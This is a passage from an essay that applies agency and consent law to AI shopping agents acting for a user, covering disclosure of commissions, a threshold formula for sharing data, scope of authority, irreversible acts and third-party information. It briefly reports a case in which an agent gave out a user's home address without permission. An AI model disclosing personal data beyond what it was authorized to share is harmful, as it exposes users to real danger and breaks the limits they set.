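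To agree to this, Ana needs to know roughly what she is agreeing to, including which decisions the agent will make, which way it tends to err, and how to look up and reverse what it has done. Telling her that the agent is 94% accurate would be misleading without adding that this figure holds for a quarter of requests.

Ana also needs to know whose interests the agent serves. Suppose the developer earns a commission when the agent chooses a certain brand of flour. A human agent must not take such a benefit from a third party without the principal's consent. Under the American Law Institute's rules, the agent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. The principal's consent must also concern a specific transaction or a type of transaction that she could expect in the ordinary course. An instruction to "use your best judgment" would not cover a secret commission.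 The same standard seems fair for a developer whose software is presented as guessing what Ana wants.

### Where the agent should stop guessing

How far an authorization to guess extends is a question of scope. Ana has probably not listed every case, so the agent has to interpret what she meant, and an interpretation needs better evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability that Ana would agree to share something, and suppose that sharing it wrongly is *k* times as bad as withholding it wrongly. Sharing then has an expected cost of *k*(1 − *p*), and withholding has an expected cost of *p*. Sharing is the better guess only if

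*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1).

If wrongly sharing and wrongly withholding are equally bad, the agent should share whenever agreement is more likely than not. If wrongly sharing is nine times as bad, the agent needs to be 90% sure, and if it is 99 times as bad, 99% sure. If the probability of agreement is 94.4%, the figure from Wu and colleagues' confident predictions, sharing is justified only when wrongly sharing is at most about 17 times as bad. That could justify sharing a phone number but hardly a medical record.

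The agent can also ask, which takes a little of Ana's attention. Asking is best when the interruption would be a smaller loss to her than the expected loss from either guess. This is rarely true when the agent is choosing between two brands of flour, but nearly always true when it is deciding whether to share her passport. Someone who authorizes an agent to use its judgment can expect it to recognize the difference. The calculation helps the agent use an authorization sensibly but does not create one. If Ana has told the agent never to share her passport, it still lacks permission to do so even if *p* is 99.9%.

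Small tasks sometimes involve high-stakes decisions. In a hypothetical from Open Casebook, Paul hires Adam to buy some first-edition gaming books. The seller, who bullied Paul at school, slips a clause into the contract that would send any claim about the bullying to private arbitration. Adam has authority to sign a contract for the books, but no reasonable person would think Paul had authorized him to give up Paul's right to a trial over something unrelated. In a 2018 case, a court held that a tax and estate-planning lawyer had no authority to agree to the arbitration clause in a client's hospital admission form.

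The new terms at Ana's grocery shop may contain a similar arbitration clause, or permission to train AI on her customer reviews. Her agent has presumably had to accept terms to buy flour before, but that doesn't show that she would let it waive a legal right, and she may never have read those terms. If the agent can recognize such a clause, it should show it to her. She could authorize it to accept arbitration clauses in general, since she is largely free to give up her rights, but she would have to mention those clauses when she does. The law also bars people from delegating some acts, such as swearing an oath.

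Irreversible acts call for more caution, even when the stakes seem modest. Presuming consent is acceptable partly because the person can correct a wrong guess. Ana can return the wrong flour, but she can't take back her address once a stranger has it. Michael and Roesner cite a Guardian report from September 2026 that Meta's agent Muse gave out a user's home address without permission, which sent a buyer to his house. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners already judge requests partly by whether they can reverse the result, and suggest that permission prompts show whether it is reversible.

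Developers can make more actions reversible by adding a delay. The agent could prepare an order, tell Ana, and place it an hour later unless she objects. This is better than acting at once, but her silence is tacit consent only if she has agreed to the arrangement and has a chance to respond. If she is asleep, she doesn't have that chance. For a large or irreversible purchase, the agent should wait for an answer.

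Circumstances can change between a user's approval and the agent's action. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a queued message may no longer have valid permission if the recipient's details have changed or the user has withdrawn her approval. The agent should therefore check that its permission is still valid just before it acts.

Even clear consent from Ana may not be enough when the data belongs to or concerns someone else. Her phone contains her sister's address, messages from friends and photographs of a neighbour's children. Ana can waive only her own objections, and a prediction of what she would permit does not show what her sister would permit. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to share it. They also distinguish information that helps an agent decide from authority to act.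 For example, a friend's message about his new job may help the agent choose a present for him, but the agent does not thereby have permission to tell the shop where he works.

An AI agent should not need written consent from everyone in its user's address book before it can use their details. If Ana asks her agent to send her sister flowers, it may give the florist her sister's address, which the florist needs to deliver them. People ordinarily share addresses for this purpose, and that norm makes the sharing acceptable without the agent having to pretend that the sister has agreed. The norm does not cover uploading the whole address book to a marketing company in return for a discount, even if Ana would accept the offer. If her sister has asked Ana to keep the address private, the agent should check with Ana before giving it even to the florist.
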